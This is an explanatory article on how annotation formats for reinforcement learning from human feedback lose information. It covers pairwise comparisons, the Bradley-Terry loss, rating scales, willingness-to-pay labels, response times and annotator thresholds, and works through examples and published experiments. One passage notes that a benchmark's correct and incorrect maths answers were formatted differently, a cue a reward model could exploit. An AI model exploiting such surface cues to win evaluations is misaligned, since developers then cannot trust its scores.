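# How coarse labels distort reward models: pairwise preferences, rating scales and emotion categories

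## From a person's reaction to a reward score

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a response, usually a chatbot's answer to a prompt, and outputs a number meant to measure how good it is. Developers train the reward model on judgments by people or other AI systems, then use its scores to train a second model or to pick among that model's outputs. When the judgments come from people, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to most requests. More generally, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a task designer often has only descriptive guidelines, which reward modelling turns into a statistical model.

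A person's judgment becomes a reward score in several steps. The person reads a response, or two side by side, and reacts. They then choose from the few answers an interface offers, such as "A is better", "4 out of 7" or "anger", and the system stores that choice as a label. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize a loss function, a formula that measures how far its scores are from fitting the labels. Finally, another model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, which supplies the rewards, except that developers have to learn the reward model from people's preferences.

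Once the database holds the label, no later step has access to the person.

### A letter to an employer

In an invented example, a woman whose father died on Sunday asks a chatbot to help her write to her employer. She pastes in the leave clause from her contract, which allows three paid days. Reply A opens with two paragraphs of condolence and drafts a long, kind email asking for "the two weeks of paid leave I am entitled to". Reply B offers no condolences, only a four-line email that requests the three paid days, gives the dates and asks about unpaid leave after that.

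An annotator who reads both replies might warm to A, grow impatient with its length, and then feel alarmed when she checks the clause. B might seem cold but also come as a relief, because a grieving person could send it unchanged. She might think A's mistake would embarrass the user in front of a manager, or that it would take ten seconds to fix. She might remember an email she wrote herself in the week of a funeral. She may end up unsure which reply she would rather have had. She still has to fill in the form, and its design determines which of these reactions are recorded.

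| Form | What the database might hold |
|---|---|
| Choice between the replies | B |
| Seven-option comparison | "B is slightly better", stored as 1 |
| Rating of each reply from 1 to 5 | A: 3, B: 3 |
| Thumbs up or down, shown A alone | Up |
| Ratings by criterion | A: warmth 5, correctness 2; B: warmth 1, correctness 5 |
| One emotion word for the reaction to A | "Sadness" |
| Comparison with a written reason | B, "A gets the leave wrong" |

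Each row is the product of a category scheme: a fixed set of labels an annotator may choose from, together with the rule for choosing. In mathematical terms a category scheme is a function *c* from possible reactions to labels, and it is many-to-one. Two different reactions *u* and *v* can share a label, *c*(*u*) = *c*(*v*), and nobody who sees only the label can work back to the reaction. (Real annotators are looser than this, and the same person may answer differently on Tuesday. One can allow for that by letting *c* return a probability for each label.)

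A bare "B" omits how strongly the annotator preferred B. Graded labels keep some of that information but don't show how large the steps are, for instance whether "slightly better" is as far from "better" as "better" is from "much better". None of the labels in the table records who judged or why. A payroll clerk who picks B because of the leave clause and a widower who picks B because condolences from software offend him leave identical entries. An annotator who was both moved and alarmed has to report a single state of mind, or a midpoint such as 3 that also fits someone who felt little.

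Labels are merged further after the annotators finish. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA prepared comparisons for training. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero. The team averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result to a whole number. Answers of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average to about −0.3, which rounds to 0. The team then dropped every pair at 0, which removed 22% of the samples. Their reasoning was sensible, since a near-zero average signals low confidence and such pairs may add noise, but the rule also discards pairs on which each annotator had a preference and they disagreed.

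### Fitting a score to the labels

For comparisons, the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every reply has a score and that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the replies, and A ≻ B means that a judge prefers A to B. The term r(x, A) is the score of reply A to prompt x. The logistic function σ turns any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1, with a difference of zero giving 50%; e is the constant 2.718. To train a reward model, developers take each stored comparison, call the chosen reply y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻, and compute

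loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where log is the natural logarithm. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the annotator actually made. If that probability is near 1 the loss is near 0; if it is small the loss is large. Training changes the model's parameters so as to lower the average loss over the whole dataset.

Suppose now that many people compare A with B, that few of them check the leave clause, and that 90% favour A. Write d for the score gap r(x, A) − r(x, B). The average loss is

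−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

and its slope is σ(d) − 0.9, so it reaches its minimum where σ(d) = 0.9. At that point the odds are 9 to 1, which means e^d = 9 and d = ln 9, about 2.2. With no gap the average loss would be 0.69; at 2.2 it is 0.33; at a gap of 4 it is back up to 0.42, because the one judge in ten who chose B has become too improbable. *Tournesol* (2021), which describes a platform where volunteers compare videos, offers a handy reading of the units: one point of score multiplies the odds by e, or roughly 2.7.

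The gap of 2.2 comes entirely from how often people chose A. Estimating it this way requires many judgments of the same pair, but RLHF datasets commonly store only one outcome per comparison. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that with a single outcome, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so in principle the fitted gap grows without limit. In practice it stays finite mostly because neural networks are smooth, meaning they tend to give similar texts similar scores.

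The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 2.2 and 0 fit as well as scores of 102.2 and 100, so a high score for B does not mean that B is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends testing a reward model on held-out pairs, calibration and downstream behaviour, and not reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

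Ratings call for a different loss. If *g* is the rating that an annotator gave reply y, and s(x, y) is the model's prediction, then

loss = ( s(x, y) − g )²

and training again lowers the average. The best-fitting prediction is the mean. If three annotators rate reply A at 5, 5 and 2, it is 4, a rating none of them gave. Squared error, or regression, ties the score to the numbers printed on the form, so adding 100 to everything would no longer go unnoticed. The price is an assumption that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

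Most datasets contain only one kind of label, so it is hard to test which works better. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for the same replies. Differences in helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the comparisons (0.90), but annotators still consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings. The two 3s in the bereavement table may therefore hide a preference that a comparison would have shown. Ratings were still slightly better for training. A reward model fitted to helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks two replies correctly, while one trained on the comparisons with plain Bradley-Terry scored 91.5. The best model used both and scored 94.1. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two methods on the same data across a pool of base models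 and found that regression on ratings did much better. Some of that difference may be because its comparison data lacked the pairs that annotators found indistinguishable, which a binary Bradley-Terry label cannot represent.

The 1.5 points on RewardBench deserve less trust. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped that benchmark in *HelpSteer3-Preference* about seven months later, partly because its correct and incorrect mathematics answers were formatted differently, which a reward model could exploit.

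### What more data can repair

A bigger dataset would help only if the missing quantity is identifiable, meaning that enough labels of the given kind would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as not identifiable if even an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences lacks the information to infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one.

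More comparisons would supply some of what a small dataset is missing. If A wins 9 of 10 comparisons, its true share could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If A wins 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 88 to 92%, and the fitted gap is between roughly 2.0 and 2.4.

Even a million more choices between A and B would not show whether people picked B for the leave clause or for its brevity. Adding pairs of replies that differ only in warmth, or only in accuracy, could begin to separate people's motives. Identifiability therefore depends on which pairs people see as well as on the form they fill in. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly point out that if annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data provide no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

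Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart using various kinds of data, even with an infinite supply. They found that noisy comparisons carry more information than perfect ones. If judges err more often when two options are close, their error rate indicates how close the options are, whereas perfect comparisons give only the order. This result depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form, as they acknowledge, and on seeing each pair many times. They also show when the ambiguity is harmless. A developer who just has to send the user either A or B needs only the order, but one who must weigh a safe reply against a gamble needs to know how much better or worse the outcomes are. If an intermediate quantity is too ambiguous for some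 purpose, so is everything computed from it, which means cleverer processing of the label "B" cannot remove the ambiguity.

It may also be that no set of scores fits people's preferences. Suppose we add a reply C, which is brief and kind but vague, and 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives every reply the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More of the same data only brings the model's predictions closer to 50%. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove more generally that Bradley-Terry training recovers the true preference probabilities when some set of scores can express them. Otherwise it finds the closest available approximation, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Showing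 annotators A against B more often than the other pairs would therefore raise A's score above B's, even if nobody's preferences changed.

### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, the most common way to collect preferences is a graded comparison, on a scale with five points if the form allows ties and an even number if it doesn't. Developers often reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, offers a tie button, and many applications collect only a thumbs up or down. Lambert adds that the HelpSteer series contains the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, and that the proportion of human to AI labels used to train the newest models is unknown.

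The 2025 HelpSteer release by Wang and colleagues has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 annotators. Annotators choose from six graded comparisons or "neither response is valid", and are asked to explain their choice in 10 to 50 words. Pairs whose answers average zero stay in the published data, but the team did not train its reward models on them.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its language models, describes a generative reward model trained on such labels. This is a language model that reasons in writing about two replies before it gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair from 1 (the first reply is far superior) to 6 (the second is). The ranking affects the reward only when the helpfulness scores tie. The system then adds 3.5 minus the ranking to the first reply's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. Replies with equal helpfulness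 scores can therefore end up further apart than replies with different scores. For example, if both replies score 3 and the ranking is 5, the first ends at 1.5 and the second at 4.5, a gap of three points. If the second had scored 4, the ranking would not have been used and the gap would have been one point.

Developers reuse the same human labels across models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the HelpSteer3 comparisons and a subset of Arena votes, and adds synthetic safety data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data and replaces the overall score with the mean of several rubric scores, where a rubric is a list of explicit criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists rubrics, human feedback and automatically checkable answers as the main sources of reward, and notes that the rubric criteria are still combined into a single number. Anthropic's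 *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, mentions paid workers who help through "preference selection".

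## Pairwise preferences record direction but not strength

A stored choice between two replies records which one the annotator preferred, but not how much better she thought it was. In place of this preference strength, a Bradley-Terry reward model uses how often people choose one reply over the other. In the example of the letter to an employer, 90% of people chose A, and that percentage alone produced a score gap of 2.2.

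### From how often to how much

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out assumptions under which the percentage of annotators who prefer a reply does measure the strength of the preference. Every reply has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal bias for that reply, and picks whichever reply looks better. Across annotators, the difference between the two replies' biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The larger the gap between the true scores, the fewer annotators have biases that reverse it, so the share who pick the worse reply measures the size of the gap relative to the spread of the biases.

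This only works if many people judge the same pair and disagreement becomes rarer at the assumed rate as the gap between the replies grows. If the biases follow a normal curve instead, the result is the model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. For the same choices, a reply that wins 99% of the time has 2.1 times the lead of one that wins 90% of the time under Bradley-Terry, but only 1.8 times under Thurstone's model.

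A worse problem is that people can agree almost unanimously about something trivial. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two pairs of replies. In one pair, the replies are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one of them. In the other, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the correctly spelled reply and the accurate one. If both win 99% of the time, Bradley-Terry training gives each a lead of ln 99, about 4.6. Hiring more annotators would only make the 99% estimate more precise. Hardly anyone has a personal taste for misspelling, so the biases in that pair are tiny, but the formula assumes the same spread of biases for every pair.

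A reward model can even give a larger lead to the less important difference. Anyone can see a spelling mistake, but only annotators who know or look up the right dose of a medicine will notice a wrong one. If 70% of annotators pick the reply with the right dose, its lead is about 0.85, less than a fifth of the lead for correct spelling.

Percentages close to 100 are awkward for another reason. The step from 99% to 99.9% raises the gap from 4.6 to 6.9, and it takes hundreds of judgments to tell the two apart. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how a small error of this kind spreads to other pairs. Suppose that 99% of people prefer A to C and 2% prefer C to B. Two reward models learn the 2% exactly but miss the 99% by about one percent in opposite directions, so that one predicts 99.99% and the other 98.01%.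 Each model then implies a prediction for A against B, which nobody has compared. By the Bradley-Terry formula, one predicts that 99.5% of people will prefer A and the other that 50% will. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96% for the higher figure, which seems to be a slip.)

The examples so far have assumed that the percentages are known, but in most preference datasets they are unknown because each pair appears only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), where 1.7 million comparisons of 130 chatbots gave each chatbot more than 26,000 matches on average. In a typical reward-model dataset, each reply appears in only one comparison, so *N* replies give *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating *N* scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. For 1,000 replies, that means thousands of comparisons, while the typical dataset would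 have 500.

Reward models can work with so few comparisons because they compute each score from the text instead of estimating it separately, so comparisons of many similar replies can stand in for repeated comparisons of one. Sun and colleagues prove that the scores from a neural network trained this way approach the true scores, apart from an added constant, if the true scores vary smoothly and the assumptions about bias hold. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, Bradley-Terry models trained on one choice per pair learned something about strength, since the sizes of their score gaps had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true sizes. Whitfill and Slocum are right that a single choice can't reveal a percentage, but they don't discuss this pooling. Pooling doesn't solve the problem in the spelling example, though, because a thousand different spelling mistakes, each judged once, would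 still produce a preference rate of about 99%.

### A theorem about trade-offs between prompts

Strength of preference matters whenever a decision involves a trade-off. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which a safe action leads to an outcome worth 0, while a risky action has equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win worth *w*. For any positive *w*, people prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss. But the risky action is worth 0.5*w* − 5 on average, so it is better only if *w* is more than 10. Ordinal labels record only the order of the outcomes, so identifying the better action takes cardinal labels, which also record how large the differences are.

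Training a language model involves a similar trade-off, because a change that improves the answer to one prompt may worsen the answer to another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal comparisons can't resolve all such trade-offs correctly. Their theorem has four premises:

- The developer has preferences over whole language models. She can compare any two, her preferences don't run in circles or jump abruptly, and mixing two models with equal amounts of a third doesn't change which she prefers. These conditions make a model's value a sum: take the average value *r*(*x*, *y*) of its responses *y* to each prompt *x*, and add up the prompts.
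- She prefers one response to another if swapping it in, with everything else unchanged, would improve any model.
- The dataset contains any number of comparisons. Each is between two responses to the same prompt and records, without error, which one she prefers.
- Training can reach only some models, namely those that the network can represent and that stay close enough to the original one. An algorithm looks at the dataset and picks a model from this feasible set.

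The theorem says that no algorithm picks the developer's favourite for every possible feasible set and every possible preference.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Say that model P gives the right dose in answer to a question about medicine but misspells a word in a thank-you note, while model Q spells the note correctly and gets the dose wrong. They are otherwise identical, and no other model is feasible. Now imagine two developers who value the corrections differently:

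| Developer | Value of the right dose | Value of correct spelling | Favourite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 100 | 1 | P |
| Greeting-card company | 2 | 5 | Q |

Both developers prefer the right dose to the wrong one and the correct spelling to the mistake, so their datasets are identical. An algorithm must therefore return the same model for both or, if it picks at random, pick each model with the same probability for both. Since P is unsuitable for the card company and Q is unsuitable for the pharmacy, returning either one to both developers gives one of them the wrong model. A million more comparisons of the same sort wouldn't help, because the relative importance of the two prompts can't be inferred from them.

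This worst-case result shows that every algorithm fails for some developer, but it doesn't estimate how often real algorithms fail. It also depends on which models training can produce. If training could produce a model that gets both the dose and the spelling right, both developers would want it, and the order of the responses would be enough to find it.

In fine-tuning, the same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, and developers usually penalize the model for moving far from where it started, so improving the answers to one prompt can limit improvement on others. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not capture how much better one is than another, largely because they consider a case without this constraint. When a system writes ten answers to one prompt and sends the user the highest-scoring one, any rescaling that preserves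 the order leaves the best answer on top.

How much they compete in practice is less clear. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but for 27% of the examples it ended higher than it began. Because overfitting can also raise held-out losses, this figure doesn't show that a better compromise was impossible.

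### Comparisons that would escape the theorem

The theorem relies heavily on keeping every comparison within one prompt. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, mainly to reduce labeling errors rather than to capture strength. Two answers that the same model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators frequently pick the wrong one. In one worked example, annotators are right 67.5% of the time, rising to 77.8% if the quality of the answers varies twice as much. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and Sun and colleagues prove that comparing them yields more correct labels under fairly general conditions.

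Such comparisons would sometimes show strength too. Suppose an annotator ranks all four answers from best to worst: right dose, correctly spelled note, misspelled note, wrong dose. Both notes lie between the two doses, so the difference between the doses must be larger, and P is the better model. But if she ranks the misspelled note below the wrong dose, either difference could be larger.

It is also unclear what ranking a thank-you note above an answer about medicine would mean. Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt doesn't change which model is best, just as it doesn't change the Bradley-Terry fit. The developer's preferences over models therefore don't determine how the note ranks against the medical answer, and annotators would have to use their own standard.

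A better question is which improvement matters more, such as "Would you rather correct the dose or the spelling?" This question has only two possible answers, and one answer is enough to tell the pharmacy from the card company. Answering it amounts to comparing models P and Q directly, a comparison the theorem's dataset leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classical result that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking differences in this way determines people's utilities up to the choice of unit and zero point.

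Skalse and colleagues show that choices between lotteries over outcomes also carry cardinal information. The pharmacy would prefer a 10% chance of correcting the dose (an expected value of 10) to the certainty of correcting the spelling (worth 1). It would keep choosing the gamble until the chance fell to 1%, which reveals the ratio of 100 to 1. The theorem therefore rules out conveying strength only for binary labels that compare two responses to a single prompt.

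The argument also assumes that annotators make no errors. If they made errors exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes, the two developers' datasets would differ. The card company's annotators would pick the correct spelling 99.3% of the time and the right dose 88% of the time. The pharmacy's would almost always pick the right dose, but would pick the correct spelling only 73% of the time. Given enough repeated judgments, an algorithm could infer which developer the data came from, and the theorem would no longer apply.

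But the 73% figure is implausible, because people who work for a pharmacy can spot a spelling mistake as well as anyone else, even if it matters little to the business. How often annotators make errors depends mostly on how hard a difference is to see, so error rates indicate the strength of a preference only when the important differences are also easy to see.

### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum propose to ask for a number. Annotators see two responses, put the better one on top and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price they would rather keep the money. Economists call this amount willingness to pay, and have long used it to measure how much people value things. Training then fits the score gaps to the stated prices:

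loss = ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w )²

where *w* is the price of moving from response *y* to response *y*′. If the pharmacy's annotators would pay $100 for the right dose and $1 for the correct spelling, the fitted gaps are 100 and 1, and model P wins. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with prices for every prompt and every pair of responses, this procedure always finds the developer's favourite model. The proof takes for granted that the stated prices are the true differences in value, and that an extra dollar is worth the same to someone however much she has already spent.

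The CardinalPrefs dataset contains more than 25,000 such judgments, made on conversations from Chatbot Arena and from a dataset by Anthropic. The five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, earned about $15 an hour. Naming a price reportedly made each item take 6 to 10% longer than a plain choice. The prices can look sensible. For a question about common data structures, one annotator entered a high value, 6.34, and the worse response consisted entirely of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". For a question about the term "nuclear family", the value was 0.13; both responses were accurate, and the better one was slightly more formal and informative.

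The payments were hypothetical, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. Even a sincere price may measure the wrong thing, because the theorem is about what the developer values, not what five annotators would spend. A healthy student, for example, might offer little for a correct answer about a stranger's medicine.

Ten dollars also means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by their standard deviation. This removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much was at stake in the items each person received. Some annotators valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1 rather than in dollars, and the dataset combines both kinds of answer. Only one person judged each item in the training data. On a small separate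 set that several people judged, they agreed about 67% of the time.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two pieces of statistical evidence that prices capture something Bradley-Terry misses, but neither is strong. One is that the distribution of prices across all the items is more peaked than a logistic distribution. But the logistic assumption in Bradley-Terry is about how judgments of the *same* pair vary, not how strengths are distributed across thousands of different pairs.

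The other is an error measure. They trained one model on prices and another on plain choices, then checked how closely each model's score gaps matched prices held out from training. The model trained on prices had 55.92% less squared error. This shows that prices are partly predictable and so aren't pure noise. The result is not an even comparison of the two methods, because only one model was trained on the kind of data used in the test.

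### Three experiments with prices

In the most direct experiment, Whitfill and Slocum tested whether prices help to choose between two whole models. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that an annotator could consider them all and say which model she preferred overall. The annotators also gave a plain choice and a price for each prompt. Starting from an equal balance between the two models, DPO adjusted the balance using the plain choices, and a version that Whitfill and Slocum call cardinal DPO adjusted it using the prices. A method succeeded if it ended up giving more weight to the model the annotator preferred overall.

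Cardinal DPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO got 44 right and DPO got 16. These counts overlap because both methods counted as right when the annotator had no preference between the models. Counting wins, as DPO does, was usually good enough, and using prices corrected slightly under half of DPO's failures.

This result is the paper's best support for its main claim, but it has weaknesses. The same person supplied the prices and the final verdict, so she might have reached that verdict by adding up the amounts she had just entered. Whitfill and Slocum also mention in an appendix that they piloted several experimental setups and expanded the one with promising results, which makes the size of the advantage harder to trust.

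In the simulated experiment, an existing reward model replaced the human annotator and scored pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO used only which score was higher. Both methods trained the same 7-billion-parameter language model. Cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The methods performed about equally on pairs with small differences, and the advantage of cardinal DPO grew with the size of the difference. Preference strength is therefore valuable when it is supplied without error and in the same units used to measure success. Human annotators can't supply it that way, so the 50% is better read as an upper limit on the gain.

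For the last experiment, Whitfill and Slocum repeated the training with the real prices from CardinalPrefs:

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
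| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Plain accuracy barely changed. Accuracy on the items that annotators or Claude considered important rose by three or four points, while accuracy on style fell by eleven. This is what one would expect if training had put more weight on large improvements and less on small ones. For a developer who shares those priorities, the gains outweigh the loss on style.

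However, 51% is barely better than chance. The results also depend heavily on a setting that controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With a looser setting, plain accuracy was 50% for DPO and 65% for cardinal DPO; with a tighter one, it was 34% for both. Cardinal DPO had the higher price-weighted accuracy at all three settings, which suggests the direction of the effect is right, but its size is unclear, particularly because Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for this experiment.

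### Inferring strength from response times and agreement

Developers might not have to ask about strength if annotators reveal it in other ways. People often answer faster when they have a strong preference, and annotation software can easily record the time. But some annotators are faster than others, and some texts take longer to read. Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, therefore compares response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator, and uses only the order of the times.

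Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. ResponseRank ranks the quick choice as the stronger preference, the slow one below it, and a dummy item with a strength of zero at the bottom. If *s*₁ is the score gap for the quick choice and *s*₂ the gap for the slow one, the probability of this ranking is

P = e^(s₁) / ( e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1 ) × e^(s₂) / ( e^(s₂) + 1 )

The left-hand fraction is the chance of drawing the quick choice ahead of both other items, and the right-hand fraction is the chance of then drawing the slow choice ahead of the dummy. Training adjusts the scores to maximize P. Gaps of 2 for the quick choice and 1 for the slow one give a P of about 0.49, while the reverse gives 0.22. Under plain Bradley-Terry, the two choices together have a probability of 0.64 either way, so training would not favor either arrangement. The dummy pushes both gaps above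 zero, so the chosen reply gets the higher score. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the method on simulated annotators. The correlation between learned and true gap sizes rose from 0.50–0.53 with Bradley-Terry to 0.56–0.68 with ResponseRank. ResponseRank also matched Bradley-Terry's results using 61 to 83% of the data. But the simulated annotators were programmed to answer faster when the gap was larger, so these results show that the method can use such a signal, not whether people provide one. In four simulated control tasks, where the method received the true preference strengths, the systems trained with it generally performed better, though often by less than the margin of error.

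A test on human judgments used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, each judged by four people. Reward models were trained with different signals of preference strength, 30 times each, and scored on RewardBench 2, the successor to the benchmark described earlier. Bradley-Terry scored 52.6. ResponseRank scored 47.2 with response times, about the same as with a random order (47.7).

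Response time was a poor signal of preference strength here for at least two reasons. It included the time annotators spent rating strength, judging several criteria and justifying their choices. It also correlated far more strongly with the length of the text (typically 0.47 for a given annotator) than with how far people agreed about the pair (−0.08). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times might still be useful in datasets where people make a simple choice and move on. But even there, quicker choices would be read as stronger preferences, so a spelling mistake that takes a second to spot would count for more than a wrong dose that may take a minute to look up.

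Agreement among the four annotators worked better, raising the score to 55.6 and letting ResponseRank match Bradley-Terry with about 30% fewer pairs. But ResponseRank used four judgments of each pair and Bradley-Terry used one, so ResponseRank needed nearly three times as many judgments in total. The extra judgments don't explain the whole gain, because when Kaufmann and colleagues gave a Bradley-Terry model the same agreement scores as target probabilities, it improved by only 0.5 points, which could be chance.

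Agreement still measures how often people choose a response, and four people can agree about a spelling mistake as easily as about a dose. The scores in this experiment improved on a simple count because annotators had marked each preference as "clear" or "slight", and a slight preference counted half as much. If annotators used "slight" for spelling and "clear" for doses, four preferences for correct spelling would rank below four for the right dose.

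Using only the words "clear" and "slight" raised the score to 53.2, which was 0.6 points above Bradley-Terry but not a statistically significant gain. The gain may have been small partly because a third of the comparisons had no counterpart with the other label to rank them against. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes most methods that use labels such as "slightly better" for adding improvised terms to the Bradley-Terry loss without modeling how people choose a label.

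## Rating scales: unequal steps, personal cut-points and how models fit them

Most forms that ask about preference strength use a Likert scale, a short set of ordered answers such as 1 to 5 or "slightly better" to "much better". These labels give more information than a choice alone, but annotators have to round their judgments to one of the available answers.

Statisticians describe this rounding with cut-points. They treat an annotator's judgment of a reply as a point on a line, say from 0 (useless) to 100 (perfect). On a five-point scale, four cut-points divide the line into five segments, one for each rating. If an annotator moves from 2 to 3 at 40 and from 3 to 4 at 70, she will give a 3 both to a reply she judges at 42 and to one she judges at 68.

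Asking her to rate the two replies again would help only if her judgment varies, because then the reply at 68 will sometimes get a 4 and the one at 42 will sometimes get a 2, and their average ratings will differ. If her judgment is perfectly steady, both will get a 3 every time.

Wang and colleagues found that HelpSteer2 annotators often preferred one of two equally rated replies. But among pairs with a strong preference, 93.4% had helpfulness ratings 3 or 4 points apart. The team also tried producing comparisons by subtracting one reply's rating from the other's, but in early experiments these were comparatively poor training data for Bradley-Terry models.

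### When the steps are uneven

Averaging ratings treats the steps between them as equal, which can be misleading when they are not. Suppose a developer tests two chatbots on the same two questions, and one gets ratings of 3 and 3 while the other gets 2 and 5. The second chatbot has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But perhaps a 2 means that the reply would mislead the user, while a 3 means that it is usable. If ratings of 1 to 5 are worth 0, 10, 60, 80 and 90 to the developer, the first chatbot averages 60 and the second 50.

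Regression on ratings has the same weakness, because reinforcement learning raises the average predicted rating across prompts. Training can therefore lower one reply from 3 to 2 if it raises another from 3 to 5. More ratings won't correct this, because the labels don't record how much the developer values each step.

One remedy is to use only the order of the ratings. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains reward models for simulated robots on ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Each training step draws one recording of a robot from each rating class and ranks the recordings by predicted reward. The loss is the average squared difference between each recording's rank and its rating. For example, if recordings rated 1, 2 and 0 are ranked 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

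Two recordings with the same rating never enter the same ranking, so training doesn't push their scores together. An earlier loss for ratings did push them together, because it pulled every recording in a class towards the midpoint between two preset boundaries. Squared error has a similar effect on chatbot replies, since every reply rated 3 gets the same target. The ranking method matched or beat earlier methods on robot benchmarks, but it can't recover the size of the steps between ratings. Kharyal and colleagues prove that if the ratings contain no errors, the method accepts every reward function that puts the classes in the right order, whatever the distances between them.

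### Strict and lenient annotators

People also place their cut-points differently. Suppose a lenient annotator gives a thumbs up to anything above 50 and a strict one only to replies above 75. If the lenient annotator rates a reply worth 60 and the strict one rates a reply worth 70, the worse reply gets the thumbs up. Either annotator would have ranked the two correctly if comparing them directly.

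In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) model people who agree on the order of the items, make no mistakes, and differ only in their threshold for a positive rating, which the platform doesn't know. A person's ratings can separate two items only if her threshold lies between them, and the platform can't tell whether it does without asking her to rate something. Ranking *n* items almost perfectly takes on the order of *n*² people, whereas on the order of *n* log *n* comparisons are enough. For 1,000 replies, ignoring constant factors, that is a million people against about 10,000 comparisons.

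A developer training a reward model would rarely need the full million, though. Villemaud and colleagues measure error by adding up how many places each item could be out of position. With *m* people and *n* items, where *m* is much larger than *n*, the total is about 2*n*²/*m* if thresholds and item quality have the same distribution. For 10,000 people and 1,000 replies, that is about 200 places, or a fifth of a place per reply. A perfect order takes infinitely many people on average, because two replies can be so close in quality that almost nobody's threshold falls between them.

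A database should record who gave each label, because a developer can then estimate how strict each annotator is, provided the same people rate many similar replies. If the ratings are anonymous, the developer can't tell whether a low rating reflects a strict annotator or a bad reply.
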